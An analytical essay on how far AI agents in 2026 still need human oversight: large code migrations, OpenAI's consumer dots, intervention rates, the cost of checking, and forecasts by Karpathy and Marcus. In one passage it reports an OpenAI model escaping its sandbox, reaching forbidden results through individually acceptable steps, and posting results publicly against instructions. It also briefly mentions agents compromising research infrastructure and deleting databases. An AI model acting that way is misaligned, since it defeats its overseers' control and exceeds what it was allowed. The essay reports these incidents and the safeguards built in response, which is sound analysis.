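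GitHub merged its AI-assisted rewrite of the Copilot runtime in 128 pull requests (proposed changes), and automated tests and human reviewers checked the work, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). But Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, stresses that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, reading them would take one person about a year of full-time work.

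GitHub's users also served as a check. The team replaced one component at a time while shipping 135 releases, so a fault would reach users in a small part of the program, which programmers could restore to its old version. Jovanović notes that the fastest way of running the new code is still optional. None of this gives a failure rate, but Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss the old program's undocumented behaviour.

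Agents are unusually well suited to porting software, because the old program can supply the right answer to almost any test. Even so, tests may not be enough for a system in constant use. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes porting the service customers use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but building trust in it was harder, because customers depend on quirks that no test covers. The engineers used the old service to check the new one, and teams of agents traced and fixed the differences.

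A few companies have gone further and stopped reading agents' code. StrongDM, a security software company, forbids humans to review code, according to Willison's *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*. Its agents work from written specifications and keep revising the code until the program behaves correctly in a set of test scenarios. People choose the scenarios and judge the results. Whether this is safe depends on how well the scenarios match what customers do, and simulated customers raise the same difficulty.

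### Consumer agents that send email and buy things

OpenAI's Dots are agents for the general public. They run all the time, each on its own cloud computer, and can send email, browse the web and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them for Pro subscribers on 29 September 2026 and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December.

Checks on OpenAI's dots combine rules, software and human approval. Users can set rules for what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that buying something through ChatGPT's Wallet feature requires the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's price-match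 policy, and waits for the user's approval before requesting a refund.

OpenAI has therefore stopped requiring human review of each step when a dot looks things up, but a person must still approve spending. Dividing the work by what users can undo is sensible, but two months of use, mostly by Pro subscribers, is too little to show how often a dot acts alone when it should have asked, or how much harm those mistakes cause.

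### How often people still step in

Agents need more help with work that has no existing answer to check against. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, among its own research staff over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent jobs that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Because the figure excludes failed jobs, the share of all such jobs that agents completed without help was even further below half.

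The figure does not show how much the interventions mattered. Some may have kept a job from failing, while others may have happened because a researcher changed her mind. Few managers would expect a human intern to work all day without asking a question, either. Still, the figure fits OpenAI's later finding that agents completed only about a third of jobs of this length without anyone stepping in.

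By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, while one human assistant at Waymo covers about 43 cars. The comparison is loose, because researchers do much besides supervising agents and could perhaps supervise more of them. Still, a car that does a fixed job and occasionally needs help is very different from an agent that a researcher has to direct.

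The need for people has already shrunk in some work. OpenAI staff say the company's agents are good at fixing problems with its internal research systems. Attendance at several teams' office hours for such problems fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI has also had to take independence away from an agent. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and let some of its staff use. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted its results on a public site despite being told to post them only internally.

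OpenAI paused access to the model. Its existing controls checked one action at a time, and the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. A person approving those steps one by one could also have missed the problem. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.

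OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. Those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion after several weeks. Cruise never resumed its driverless service. OpenAI could restart more easily because the users were its own staff and it didn't need a regulator's permission.

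On the day OpenAI published that account, it shut down the service that runs its training environments because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later paused some training for two weeks. This shows how quickly a similar problem can appear elsewhere. It does not show that the new monitor failed, because that monitor covered staff use of the long-running model.

### What checking costs

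Suppose a job takes four hours by hand, and checking an agent's version takes half an hour. By Mollick's formula, delegating saves time whenever the agent's success rate *p* is above 12.5%, provided the person who checks the work spots every failure and redoes it. If she misses one in ten, and a missed failure costs *D* hours to put right later, the average time per job becomes

0.5 + (1 − *p*)(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × *D*) hours

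If she doesn't check at all, she saves the half hour but pays for every failure in full, so the average is (1 − *p*)*D*. Comparing these formulas gives two separate thresholds:

| Cost of a missed failure | Delegating with a check pays above | Dropping the check pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 20% success | 86% success |
| 40 hours | 54% | 98.5% |
| 400 hours | 92% | 99.86% |

Mollick's case for delegating early and Karpathy's case for more nines of reliability are therefore compatible. Delegating can be worthwhile when agents succeed well under 90% of the time, but dropping the human check often requires 99% or 99.9%. In October, OpenAI's agents finished between a third and a half of jobs of roughly this length by themselves. That is enough to justify delegating if a missed failure wastes a day's work, but not if it wastes a week's. Neither that rate nor the agents' 79% success rate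 at checking training runs is high enough to drop the human check in any row of the table.

Checking also limits how much one person can deliver. At half an hour each, she can check 16 results in an eight-hour day. If 46% are good and she throws away the rest, she ends the day with about 29 hours' worth of work. A perfect agent would raise that to 64 hours. She could deliver more than that only if checking took less time, as it did for Bun.

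### Reviewers who fall behind or stop looking

Some teams have already reached that limit. Microsoft let a coding agent work on .NET, a large set of programming tools that many companies depend on. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests and people merged 535 of them, and review became the bottleneck. At OpenAI, a team that began with three engineers used agents to write an entire program of about a million lines in five months. Each engineer got through about 3.5 pull requests a day. If each took half an hour to check, review would take nearly two hours a day, which is manageable, but at ten times the output it would take about 17.5 hours.

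A reviewer under that pressure may approve work without really looking at it. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its requests, though no one can tell from that figure alone how many deserved approval. Sonar, a software company, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers in January 2026. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before saving it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from alarming figures, and people may not report their own habits accurately.

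In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car formally had human supervision for the whole trip, but the NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier.

Good business surveys provide little information about how closely people supervise AI agents. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large random sample of American firms whether they use AI, a sound way to measure how widely AI has spread. But a firm might answer yes because an agent pays its suppliers without anyone checking, or because its owner asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement. Consultancies ask more detailed questions about agents, but usually of managers who chose to respond, and managers may not know how carefully their staff read an agent's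 work before approving it.

### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months of forecasting that agents would take a decade to work properly. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December. He called this the biggest change to how he programmed in about twenty years. In February he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked until December.

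In January he advised people to watch agents closely on any code they cared about. He compared the agents' mistakes to those of a slightly careless junior programmer, who makes a wrong assumption and carries on without asking. In February he added that agents still needed direction and oversight, and did best on well-specified tasks with testable results.

These statements weaken Karpathy's forecast, but they are not a retraction. He predicted a decade for something like an employee or an intern, and his later remarks are about programming. They do show that agents can become useful suddenly. An agent that gets 60% of jobs right may be more trouble than it is worth to a busy programmer, while one that gets 85% right may be her main tool, even though the gain is less than one nine.

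### Which forecasts have failed

The strong form of the stall forecast has failed for programming. Nobody could have ported Bun in 11 days if agents needed a person to approve each step of a long job. The sceptics who thought office work must wait until cars could drive everywhere were wrong about programming, because Bun's tests provided a million quick checks of whether the result was right, which driving lacks.

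Bun is also evidence against the claim that failures must be very rare before people stop reviewing everything, at least for work with strong tests and easy repairs. Its team merged code that no person had read in full, found 19 regressions, fixed them and kept the new version. This is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work, since people might stop using an agent that made 19 wrong payments.

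The forecast of a delay has held so far for research and other open-ended work. Agents are doing more of this work and doing it better, but people still intervene in most of the longer tasks that succeed. The forecast has also held for spending money, where OpenAI still requires the user's approval. That requirement is weaker evidence about reliability, because OpenAI might keep it for legal reasons or to reassure customers even if its agents seldom made a bad purchase.

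In a 2023 essay, Marcus wrote that there were no truly self-driving cars yet, since every one had a safety driver or someone who could help remotely. Waymo's cars still have remote help, so by his definition little has changed, though they now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. He also expected all-purpose virtual assistants to have the same trouble as self-driving cars with unusual situations, probably for years. The cases of agents deleting databases in 2025 and 2026 support that prediction, but people kept using agents.

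Karpathy's forecast of a decade runs until about 2035, so it is too early to judge. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Karpathy had something closer to a colleague in mind. If he had meant a system like OpenAI's, his forecast would have been about nine years too cautious. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which will test the forecast much sooner than 2035 if OpenAI also reports how often people had to step in.
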